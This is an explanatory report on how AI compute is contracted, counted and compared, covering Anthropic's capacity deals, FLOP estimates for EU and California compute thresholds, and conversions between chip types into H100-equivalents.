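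The companies then expanded the deal several times. By October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. It would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. The initial periods now end in January and March 2027, so the contracts could end as early as late April and late June, as Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates. Even if Anthropic paid the full rate from December to the end of June, it would pay $21.7 billion, or 18% of the maximum.

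Ninety days is a short time to replace a data centre. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. In November 2026 an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts circulated on X, suggesting that the SpaceX deal would not run past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, and Infobae found no report that either side had given notice. A laboratory should not rely on capacity that its supplier can withdraw in 90 days to meet a three-year promise of chips to a team.

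Contracts without an exit move the risk to the customer and its backers. One group of lenders is financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune report, Broadcom has guaranteed that if Anthropic stops paying, it will cover the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. With $40 billion outstanding and a sale price of $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion. A ratings analyst told Fortune that TPUs are harder to lease to other customers than Nvidia's GPUs, because fewer customers can use them. That may be partly why SpaceX can accept a short contract while Broadcom's lenders want a long one.

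### What 20,000 chips for three years delivers

Suppose the example laboratory rents its team's 20,000 H100s from a cloud provider and announces a three-year contract. At full capacity from the first day, the chips would provide 525.6 million GPU-hours. Under the contract, however, the provider installs the chips at an even pace over the first six months and guarantees 95% availability, and the end date is fixed.

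During the ramp, an average of 10,000 chips are missing for 4,380 hours, so the team loses 43.8 million GPU-hours. The availability guarantee then applies to the remaining GPU-hours.

| Step | GPU-hours over three years | Share of the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| As announced | 525.6 million | 100% |
| After the six-month ramp | 481.8 million | 92% |
| Guaranteed at 95% availability | 457.7 million | 87% |

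The guaranteed total equals about 17,400 chips running without interruption for three years. The provider may well exceed 95% availability, but the contract does not require it to. Raising the guarantee to 99% would add 19.3 million GPU-hours. Letting each batch of chips run for three years from its own delivery date would add 41.6 million, so in this case the end date affects the total more than the availability guarantee does.

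The loss falls mostly in the first year, when the laboratory gets only 71% of the announced hours. In the previous section, the laboratory promised the team at least 43.8 million GPU-hours every quarter, but the provider guarantees only 10.4 million in the first quarter, 31.2 million in the second, and 41.6 million in each quarter after that. If the provider delivered only the guaranteed hours, it would keep to the contract, but the laboratory would break its promise to the team every quarter. To guarantee the quarterly minimum after the ramp, the laboratory would have to rent about 21,050 chips, and it would need other capacity for the first six months.

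The price per guaranteed hour also depends on which chips the laboratory pays for. If it pays $2 an hour for every installed chip, including those out of service, its bill is $963.6 million, or $2.11 per guaranteed hour. If it has to pay for all 20,000 chips from the first day, the price rises to $2.30 per guaranteed hour.

An exit right would have a much larger effect than any of this. If either side could give 90 days' notice at the end of the first year, the provider would be committed for only about 15 months. The guaranteed total would fall to 166.4 million GPU-hours, less than a third of the announced total.

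### How the commitments appear in accounts

A purchase commitment, or purchase obligation, is money that a company has agreed to pay for goods or services it has not yet received. Companies disclose it in the notes to their accounts and record the cost later. According to its prospectus, quoted by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic recognises compute expenses "as compute becomes available to us".

A lease gives the customer control of particular equipment or a particular building. Under US accounting rules, it goes on the customer's balance sheet when the supplier makes the asset available. Before that, the customer discloses it as a lease that has not yet begun. In July 2026, the data-centre company TeraWulf disclosed a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) includes it among Anthropic's arrangements, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. The accounting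 category can also be a clue to the substitution clause, because a contract is generally a service, not a lease, if the supplier can in practice swap the machines and would profit from doing so.

The supplier reports its side of the deal as remaining performance obligations, often called backlog, which are contracted sales it has not yet recorded as revenue. Google Cloud's backlog was more than $460 billion in its last results before June 2026. A supplier generally counts only the period in which the customer is bound, so a deal with a 90-day exit adds much less to backlog than its headline value.

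Anthropic's figures show how far apart these measures can be. The first two rows of the table come from Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) and the next two from National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The last row is calculated from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, which reports that compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%.

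| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Purchase commitments and leases, 10 November 2026 | $900.9 billion |
| Part of that total due by 30 September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| Purchase commitments alone, 2 November 2026 | $313.8 billion |
| Possible payments under deals with no fixed amount, excluded from the total | $150–175 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure expenses, January to September 2026 | About $18.8 billion |

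The largest amount is 48 times the smallest. Less than 8% of it falls due in the first year, and some of the spending extends to 2045, which means much of the money is for hardware that nobody has built yet. Some of the money is not for chips. Anthropic increasingly leases data centres and chips under separate contracts, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* explains, and it needs both for a working cluster.

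A commitment total can fall while installed capacity rises. When the example laboratory signs its contract, it has a commitment of $963.6 million and no chips. Six months later it has all 20,000 chips, and the commitment has fallen to $876 million. At the start of the contract's last month, the laboratory still has all the chips, but the commitment is down to about $29 million.

These totals also do not measure use. A customer may leave some of its chips idle, or can buy more than it committed to if it runs short. When demand exceeded its supply, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts.

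A supplier's revenue is better evidence of delivery, because the supplier normally records it as it provides the capacity. In its filing for the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its revenue to an unnamed "Customer B", which a Bloomberg source identified as Anthropic. That revenue is for capacity SpaceX made available, whether or not the customer used all of it.

Adding up the suppliers' backlogs would not give the industry's capacity either, because some suppliers rent from each other. Google said it needed SpaceX's GPUs to meet demand from its own customers. The same chip could therefore be used to fulfill both SpaceX's contract with Google and Google's contract with a customer.

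## Counting operations for a quota or a legal threshold

The developer has to estimate how many operations went into training a model, because a regulator cannot work out the number from the company's accounts. The developer can base the estimate on either the model's design or the hardware that trained it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods for companies that need to know whether the EU's AI Act places extra duties on them.

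### Two formulas

The model formula applies to dense transformers. A transformer is the usual design for a language model, and it is dense if it uses every parameter to process every token.

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

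Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a useful historical example because the numbers are public. That is unusual: Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, noted that most well-known commercial models come without a published operation count. Llama has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

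The hardware formula is the one the research team's yearly total came from:

Training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

With the same assumptions as before (989 trillion FLOP/s and 40% utilisation), an H100 performs 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. Llama's training would take about 26.6 million GPU-hours, or 20,000 H100s running for 55 days. That is believable for a company of Meta's size, so the model formula's answer is at least not wrong by a factor of ten. A proper check would start from the developer's log of hours. If the developer had logged 30 million GPU-hours, the hardware count would be 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 13% above the model count.

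Most of the uncertainty comes from the utilisation rate. The European Commission gives the example of a small language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. It assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but at 40% the result would be 5.3 × 10^23.

Engineers also use "utilisation" in two senses. Model FLOP utilisation includes only the operations in the model formula, while hardware FLOP utilisation includes every operation the chip performs. If a developer supplies the model figure, the hardware formula returns the model count, because the developer calculated the utilisation from that count. An auditor who wants an independent check has to ask how the developer measured the utilisation.

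### Why the counts differ

The most common reason is recomputation. During training, a chip needs the intermediate results of each calculation again when it adjusts the parameters. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard and recalculate them. If a developer does this for the whole model, each parameter takes part in eight operations per token instead of six, a third more.

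Suppose a developer uses the model formula to declare a run of 10^25 FLOP, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. Full recomputation would explain 0.33 × 10^25 of the gap, and steps repeated after crashes might explain the other 0.17 × 10^25. The Commission lets developers leave out recomputation, so the declaration could be honest, and the model would not exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. But an inspector who measured the chips would find 50% more than the developer declared.

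The reverse case is more worrying, because if inspectors get used to gaps of this size, a developer could do 50% more training and report the extra as recomputation. A declaration should therefore give both numbers and itemise the difference.

Number formats affect only the hardware count. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so an auditor who used the 16-bit peak speed for an 8-bit run would get about half the true total. Under the Commission's guidelines, all operations count equally, whatever their precision, so a team that switches to 8-bit numbers can reach a legal threshold with roughly half the chip-hours.

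Data sheets can also lead to overcounting. Nvidia's chips can skip half of the multiplications if the parameters contain zeros in a regular pattern, called structured sparsity, and Nvidia advertises double the speed for that case. This raises the H100's advertised 16-bit speed to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, the same as its ordinary 8-bit speed. Most training runs don't use the pattern, so anyone who uses the doubled figure for them will count twice as many operations as the chips performed.

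The model formula is easy to misapply to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. A hypothetical model might have 1 trillion parameters, use 50 billion of them for each token, and train on 15 trillion tokens. The formula should count only the active parameters, which gives 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold. Counting all the parameters gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the threshold.

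Failed runs are the last common cause. A log of GPU-hours includes jobs that crashed and versions the developer abandoned halfway, but the model formula includes only the tokens used to train the finished model.

### What belongs in the total

Even with a perfect count, regulators must decide which work to attribute to the model. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that they count only pre-training, the large run on general data that gives a model most of its abilities, because the research linking compute to performance had measured only that stage. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on more specialised data, usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training and rarely more than 14%. Heim and Koessler also thought it impractical to repeat the count every time another company fine-tuned the model.

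But those percentages only describe what developers were doing at the time. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, imagine a developer whose model is just below a threshold. Training a better model from scratch would exceed it, so the developer fine-tunes the old one on general data, and a rule that covers only pre-training doesn't count the extra compute. They estimate that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, around 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute, and they would count it from 15%.

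The Commission has no such minimum. It generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including any that directly updates the parameters. This covers reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. The compute used to generate the attempts probably counts too, as compute for producing synthetic data (data that an AI model generates). Compute for training a separate model to score the attempts doesn't count.

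Synthetic data and distillation are where the choice of rule matters most. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose the teacher is the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and the student has 70 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which the teacher wrote. The student's training takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the teacher's text adds 0.8 × 10^24. The total depends on three decisions:

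| Rule or situation | Total for the student |
|---|---|
| Count the student's training and the text it used | 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The same, but the teacher wrote 10 trillion tokens and the developer kept the best tenth | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Count the teacher's own training as well, with no discarded text | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

The Commission counts the compute used to generate discarded text, which puts the second student over the EU's threshold. The first student is under it because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. The Commission also excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text. A developer slightly over the threshold could apparently get below it by publishing the teacher's text.

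If a developer merges several models or starts from an existing one, the Commission adds the compute that went into the originals to the new model's total. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so very few companies that adapt the model would take on these duties.

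Pistillo and Villalobos would instead adjust the count for the compute that reuse saves, which they estimate at up to a factor of ten. A student model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^25. For expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, they suggest allowing for a saving of 20% to 76%. A regulator would find these ranges hard to apply, because a law has to specify a single number and the experiments behind the ranges were not designed to measure the savings.

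Compute spent on abandoned experiments is the hardest to assign to a model. The Commission excludes compute that helped only through the lessons people learned from it, such as exploratory research that led to a more efficient training method. Such an experiment may improve several later models, and any division of its compute among them would be arbitrary. With this exclusion, the legal total can be much smaller than the compute the project used.

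### Seven principles

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles for writing such rules. They wanted rules that are hard to game, don't penalise safety work, and can be applied the same way by companies in different countries. They compared their principles with a draft of the Commission's guidelines, which counted the compute used to train distillation teachers. The Commission dropped that from the final version, so the table compares the principles with the final text.

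| Principle | What it is meant to prevent | Final EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything the developer spends on the way to the final system | Hiding compute in teachers, discarded versions or recomputation | Partly: none of these three is clearly included |
| Leave out free, openly available resources | Impossible research into other people's work | Leave out public synthetic data, but count reused models |
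| Leave out work that only reduces risks to society | Penalising developers for safety work | Leave out testing, but count safety training |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Demands for precision that nobody can meet | Allow an error of 30% |
| Require an itemised report that others can audit | Unexplained estimates and exemptions | Require a total and a description of the method |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Avoiding one threshold by shifting spending | Use compute only |
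| Update thresholds and standards regularly | Rules that technology has overtaken | Allow updates, with no schedule |

The first principle would change the totals most. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted training budget of $6 million. DeepSeek produced it partly by distilling a stronger model, R1, and the $6 million excludes R1's training. Casper and colleagues would also count operations that the chips perform but the model didn't strictly need, such as multiplications by zero.

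They note that the exemption for open resources has a loophole. A developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and leave the compute used to train it out of the count. They suggest that regulators count the compute behind anything the developer released in, for example, the six months before the project began. A similar exception would close the gap in the Commission's rule on public synthetic data.

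The exemption for safety work will cause the most arguments because, as with a safety floor, someone has to distinguish safety research from capability research. Casper and colleagues would require the developer to justify each exemption in the itemised report, which would list every activity with its purpose, its compute and cost, the calculation, and the evidence for any estimate. They also argue for a separate cost threshold, because a developer could stay under a single threshold by choosing between data from human experts, which is expensive but needs no compute, and machine-generated data, which is cheap but needs a lot of compute.

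### The legal thresholds

The EU's threshold has been law since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains.

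California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains what the law counts, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the resulting duties.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
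| Who counts | The provider that puts the model on the EU market | The developer |
| What counts | All compute that adds to the model's capabilities, with the Commission's exceptions | The original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| When notice is due | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it | The duties are to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share risk assessments and report serious incidents |
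| Permitted error | 30% of the reported estimate | The definition includes no margin |

At 40% utilisation, the research team's 20,000 H100s would cross the EU's threshold after about 15 days of training and California's after 146. The compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's.

The EU's notification deadline often falls before training ends. The Commission expects a provider to estimate the total before the main run begins, since the provider has to plan its compute in advance anyway. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the provider has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider has to keep tracking the total for as long as it develops the model. The notice gives the total to two significant figures and explains the method.

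A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP has no duty to notify, but with the 30% margin, the true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The Commission's guidelines describe how it will enforce the law, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

SB 53 also has a revenue test. Some of its rules apply only to "large" developers, which PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* defines as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates. A start-up with one very large training run could therefore have fewer duties than an established company with a run of the same size.

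New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *California's SB 53*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum while the act was still a bill, contrasted the two states' approaches to harm and noted that New York's version required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. A developer subject to both laws should check New York's final definitions rather than assume that an operation count prepared for California will also satisfy New York's law.

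### A cap of 10^24 operations

None of these laws sets a quota, because a developer can cross the threshold and keep training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a 2025 proposal for an international agreement that would set one. The agreement would ban pre-training above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would monitor permitted runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times the pre-training cap. The research team's chips would reach that cap in 35 hours.

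Counting rules matter more under a cap than under a disclosure law. With the Commission's 30% margin, a developer could declare 10^24 FLOP after using 1.3 × 10^24. An error of that size delays some paperwork under a disclosure law, but it permits a model that an agreement capping training at 10^24 FLOP bans. To ensure that actual use stays under the cap, the agreement would have to treat any declared figure above 7.7 × 10^23 as a violation.

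The cap also applies to each run, not to a developer's yearly total. At 40% utilisation, the research team could train about 250 models a year just below the limit. The agreement would therefore need something like the Commission's rule on merged models to stop a developer from training several permitted models and combining them. It would also need a way to detect when a developer splits one large run across many small sites.

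### A weakening proxy

All of these rules use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and critics doubt that it is a good one. Gupta and colleagues argue that the thresholds have no basis in real outcomes. In one of their examples, a model built to outline objects in images scored 81.7 on a standard test with 170 million parameters, while a general model with 3 billion parameters scored 73.4. They also show that image models improved from 81.8% to 84.4% accuracy in less than a year while the operations they needed fell by 42%. That comparison is weaker evidence about training compute, because the counts are around 10 to 18 billion operations, which is roughly the work of processing one image and far too little to train a model. The general point is still sound, and the Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

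Developers can also move compute from training to running the model, because a model can often do better on a hard problem if it uses more operations to work out the answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of compute per answer can replace about 99% of the training compute. Neither the EU nor California counts the compute that customers use to run a model, so a developer could stay below a threshold by training a smaller model and using more compute for each answer.

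A fixed threshold also goes out of date as training runs grow, because a threshold meant for the most advanced models comes to include many ordinary ones. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, which means a tenfold increase in around 20 months. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above the EU's threshold at the end of 2024. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months. The Commission had listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to a change.

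Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, but argue that a threshold should only be a first filter. A developer can easily calculate a model's training compute before the model exists, but can't test its abilities until afterwards. In their view, crossing the threshold should lead to a notice and then to proper evaluations, which should determine the precautions the developer has to take. They add that the threshold could reasonably be lowered, because developers can do more with the same compute, or raised, if the models above it turn out to be fairly harmless.

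A filter based on compute can accommodate models that cross the threshold but turn out to be harmless. In the EU, the provider of such a model can present evidence that it poses no systemic risk. But the filter misses dangerous models that stay below the threshold. The Commission can deal with some of these by designating them on other grounds, such as their capabilities. A US executive order, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's legislature left the problem for later, acknowledging in the text of its law (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be necessary.

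The reply doesn't work for a cap, because a cap has no second stage. It forbids training a model that needs 2 × 10^24 FLOP, even if the model would have passed every safety test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that an ideal agreement might instead approve each project based on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. The paper uses compute thresholds because the science of AI safety is not yet good enough to base an agreement on safety cases.

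## Converting different chips into one unit

A company can add up its chips or GPU-hours directly only if the chips are alike, and often they aren't. Anthropic, for example, uses Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. To calculate its total compute, or one team's share of it, such a company needs conversion rates between chip types.

The most common unit is the H100-equivalent. A chip's value in this unit is its peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* uses peak speeds without the doubling for structured sparsity. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was widely used and because a number of familiar chips is easier to picture than a number of operations per second.

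| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 0.315 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 | 0.66 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 1 |
| Google TPU v7 | About 4,600 | About 2.3 |
| Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | 5,000 | 2.53 |

The A100 is too old to support 8-bit floating-point numbers, so its speed is for 8-bit integers.

### A fleet of old and new chips

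Suppose the example laboratory had 50,000 A100s and 50,000 GB200s instead of 100,000 H100s, and gave its research team 20,000 of the A100s. It could truthfully announce that the team has 20% of its chips. In H100-equivalents, the team has much less:

Laboratory: 50,000 × 0.315 + 50,000 × 2.53 = 142,250

Team: 20,000 × 0.315 = 6,300, or 4.4% of the total

One GB200 has the peak speed of about eight A100s, so the laboratory could replace the team's 20,000 A100s with 2,490 GB200s. Even if the team got every A100, it would have only 11% of the laboratory's capacity. To give the team 20% using only GB200s, the laboratory would need to allocate 11,245 of them.

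If the 1% to 2% that OpenAI's safety team reportedly got was a share of the company's chips, the team's share of computing capacity was even smaller, because it got the oldest chips.

### What peak speed leaves out

Peak speed measures only arithmetic, and chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The H100 and H200 have the same peak, but SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the H100 and 141 for the H200, which can also read its memory 43% faster. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes if each parameter is a 16-bit number, which fits on a server with eight H200s but not on one with eight H100s. Reading speed matters most when a model writes text, because the chips have to read its parameters from memory again for each new token.

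The links between chips also differ. An H100 server connects eight chips at 450 gigabytes per second each, while a GB200 rack connects 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second each. The chips in one rack can therefore share work on a very large model that H100s would have to spread over many servers, using the much slower links between them. Faster links between chips don't help an experiment that fits on one chip.

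Newer chips can also compute with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot. The GB200 can perform 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and the GB300 15,000 trillion, but both count as 2.53 H100s because the conversion uses 8-bit speed. Epoch AI compares chip prices using a different measure, peak speed multiplied by the number of bits. On that measure, a GB300 is worth 3.8 H100s, while a GB200 is still worth 2.53.

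Software updates can change an installed chip's real speed. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) repeats Nvidia's claim that better software made the GB200 up to five times faster in four months at tasks that need a quick response. That figure is a best case, but a conversion based on peak speed would miss even a much smaller improvement.

### Measuring a set workload

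One alternative is to run the same job on different chips and compare the results. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, does this with a set of standard AI models. Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown* reports that eight of Nvidia's B200s produced 65,770 tokens per second on Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model, while eight H200s produced 31,383. That makes a B200 worth 2.1 H200s, close to the 2.27 ratio of their peak speeds.

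AMD's MI300X has a specified peak 32% higher than the H200's, but an entry with 16 MI300Xs reached only 43% of the H200's speed per chip. These results come from MLPerf's open division, where entrants may alter the model, so the chip itself may not be the cause.

Even chips with the same peak 8-bit throughput can run at different speeds in benchmarks. NVIDIA's benchmark page, *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, shows the GB300 outperforming the GB200 by 19% to 39% per chip on four models. But on one of those models, a server with eight B300s was slightly slower than one with eight of the older B200s. Different companies submitted the two server results and used different software.

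The choice of job can matter more than any of this. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents Epoch AI's index for inference, which accounts for memory and the links between chips. The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. It assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier material in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, a GB300 is worth eight H200s on this index, three times what the peak speeds suggest.

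The index is also calculated rather than measured. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted speed. The ratio of eight could still be right if the H200 also reaches about half its predicted speed, but the report does not test that chip.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, measures something similar directly. It replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents and finds how many agents a system can run at once without becoming too slow. NVIDIA claims that the GB300 can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. This is a seller's best case, and a figure per megawatt can't be used directly as a rate per chip, but the claim supports the view that 2.53 is too low for this kind of work.

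### Market price

A company could also convert chips by cost. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100 in 2022 and 2023, $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2025, and $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200. At the midpoints of these ranges, an A100 is worth 0.48 H100s and a GB200 is worth 1.44.

A chip's price reflects its memory, links between chips and software, because buyers care about all of them, but it also reflects shortages and the seller's profit margin. Price works especially badly as a conversion measure for chips that a company designs for itself. Epoch AI's estimates imply that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about 15% as much as an H100, mostly because Amazon doesn't pay Nvidia's margin. A Trainium2 would therefore count as 0.15 H100s by price, compared with 0.66 by peak speed.

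The table applies several conversions to the team's 20,000 A100s. The memory row assumes the version of the A100 with 80 gigabytes.

| Conversion | One A100 | One GB200 | Team's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Memory | 1 | 2.33 | 12% |
| Purchase price | 0.48 | 1.45 | 9.9% |
| Peak 8-bit speed | 0.315 | 2.53 | 4.4% |
| Peak speed, with 4-bit numbers on the GB200s only | 0.315 | 5.05 | 2.3% |

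The price row flatters the team, because nobody would pay the 2023 price for an A100 now.

Converting chips by peak speed works best for large training runs, which keep the chips busy with arithmetic. A company can improve the conversion by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the utilisation its own training runs achieve on that chip. For inference, a conversion based on peak speed can be badly wrong, so the company should instead measure how many typical requests each chip handles within a stated response time.

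Small experiments are harder to convert because many can't fill a new chip. Rental price is probably the best guide for them, since it is what the team would have to pay for a replacement. A safety team is likely to do all three kinds of work, so no single conversion rate will describe its allocation well.

### Exchange rates in public research computing

Public research centres have had to share out very different machines for decades. The simplest unit they use is the node-hour, one server held for one hour. It works well if all the servers in a machine are the same. Many centres instead use a service unit, which each defines for its own machine so that it can charge more units for time on better hardware.

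ACCESS, a US programme funded by the National Science Foundation, adds a common currency by giving researchers credits that they exchange for time on a particular machine. ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* describes a credit as worth roughly one core-hour, meaning one core of an ordinary processor for one hour. Each machine's operator sets the exchange rate in a shared registry, and researchers can look up what their credits will buy before exchanging them.

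Jetstream2, one of the machines in the programme, charges these rates:

| Use of Jetstream2 | Credits |
|---|---|
| One virtual core for an hour, ordinary machine | 1 |
| One virtual core for an hour, large-memory machine | 2 |
| One virtual core for an hour, machine with a GPU | 2 |
| A suspended machine | 75% of its normal rate |
| A stopped machine | 50% of its normal rate |

The smallest kind of ACCESS project can receive up to 400,000 credits, enough for 400,000 core-hours on Jetstream2's ordinary machines or 200,000 on its GPU machines. Researchers get half the credits at the start and half after a progress report. They can also turn unused machine time back into credits, according to a user's guide from the Zwicky Transient Facility, an astronomy project.

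An operator can refuse to exchange credits if its machine is too busy, so holding credits does not reserve capacity. ACCESS's *Use credits* explains that the programme awards the largest projects time on specific machines instead of credits.

LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, has accounted for memory by charging each job on its shared GPU servers for whichever resource the job takes the largest share of. A job that uses an eighth of a server's GPUs but half of its memory is charged for half the server, because other users can't do much with the server's spare GPUs if it has no spare memory.

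The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), another US programme, has no such common unit. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises applicants to estimate their GPU-hours and name the types of GPU on which their programs have already run. A committee with a member from every provider then matches projects to machines. Companies supply some of the computing time. *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, by the cloud provider Voltage Park, describes the company's contribution as one million H100 hours, a figure anyone can convert because it specifies the chip.

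CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated that the pilot's early resources were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. It had to leave out 750,000 of the pilot's roughly 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours because they weren't assigned to any particular machine. It also left out one system that could not do arithmetic on 16-bit numbers.

An AI company could copy several of these rules. It could publish its rates before teams choose their chips, charge for the hours a team holds chips even if it doesn't use them, and charge more for chips with extra memory or faster links. For a large promise, such as 20% of its compute, it should name the hardware, as ACCESS does for its largest awards. It should not copy the operators' right to refuse an exchange, because a safety team with plenty of credits could then be turned away whenever the chips were busy, much as OpenAI's team was when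 it asked for flex compute.

### Fixing the rates

Dean and Larsen want AI companies to publish their conversion ratios with every report on compute use. Without the ratios, a reader can't tell what a percentage means. The laboratory could report any figure from 2.3% to 20% for the same 20,000 A100s. If it chose the conversion method after seeing the results, it would probably choose the one whose result looked best.

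The company should also set the ratios before a reporting period begins and keep them fixed until it ends. Suppose the laboratory used measured speeds, and a software update in the middle of a quarter doubled the GB200's rate from 2.53 to 5.06. The team's share would fall from 4.4% to 2.3%, and the share of a team with GB200s would rise, though neither team had gained or lost chips. If the company needs new ratios, it can report one period under both the old and the new ones, so that readers can tell which changes come from the allocation and which from the new ratios. It should also publish the GPU-hours for each type of chip, which would let outsiders apply their own ratios.

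A promise that lasts several years needs to specify its conversion ratios. If the laboratory promised the team 28,450 H100-equivalents, it would have to provide 11,245 chips counted at 2.53 each. If it later counted its newest chips at eight each, it could claim to have kept the promise with only 3,556 of them.

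## Measuring how much ageing hardware still delivers

A conversion ratio applies only to working chips. If the example laboratory keeps its research team on the same 20,000 H100s for three years, some chips will break and others may spend more hours under repair. The team will also want to run programs that didn't exist when the laboratory bought the chips, and the accountants will lower the chips' book value every year. People call all of these changes ageing, but only breakage and repair time reduce the number of operations the fleet can perform.

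An old chip that runs new programs inefficiently, such as an A100 running a model designed for 8-bit floating-point numbers, can still do as much arithmetic as when it was new. Any allowance for this inefficiency belongs in the conversion ratio. A lower value in the accounts does not reduce the amount of computing the chip can do.

### A formula for usable chips

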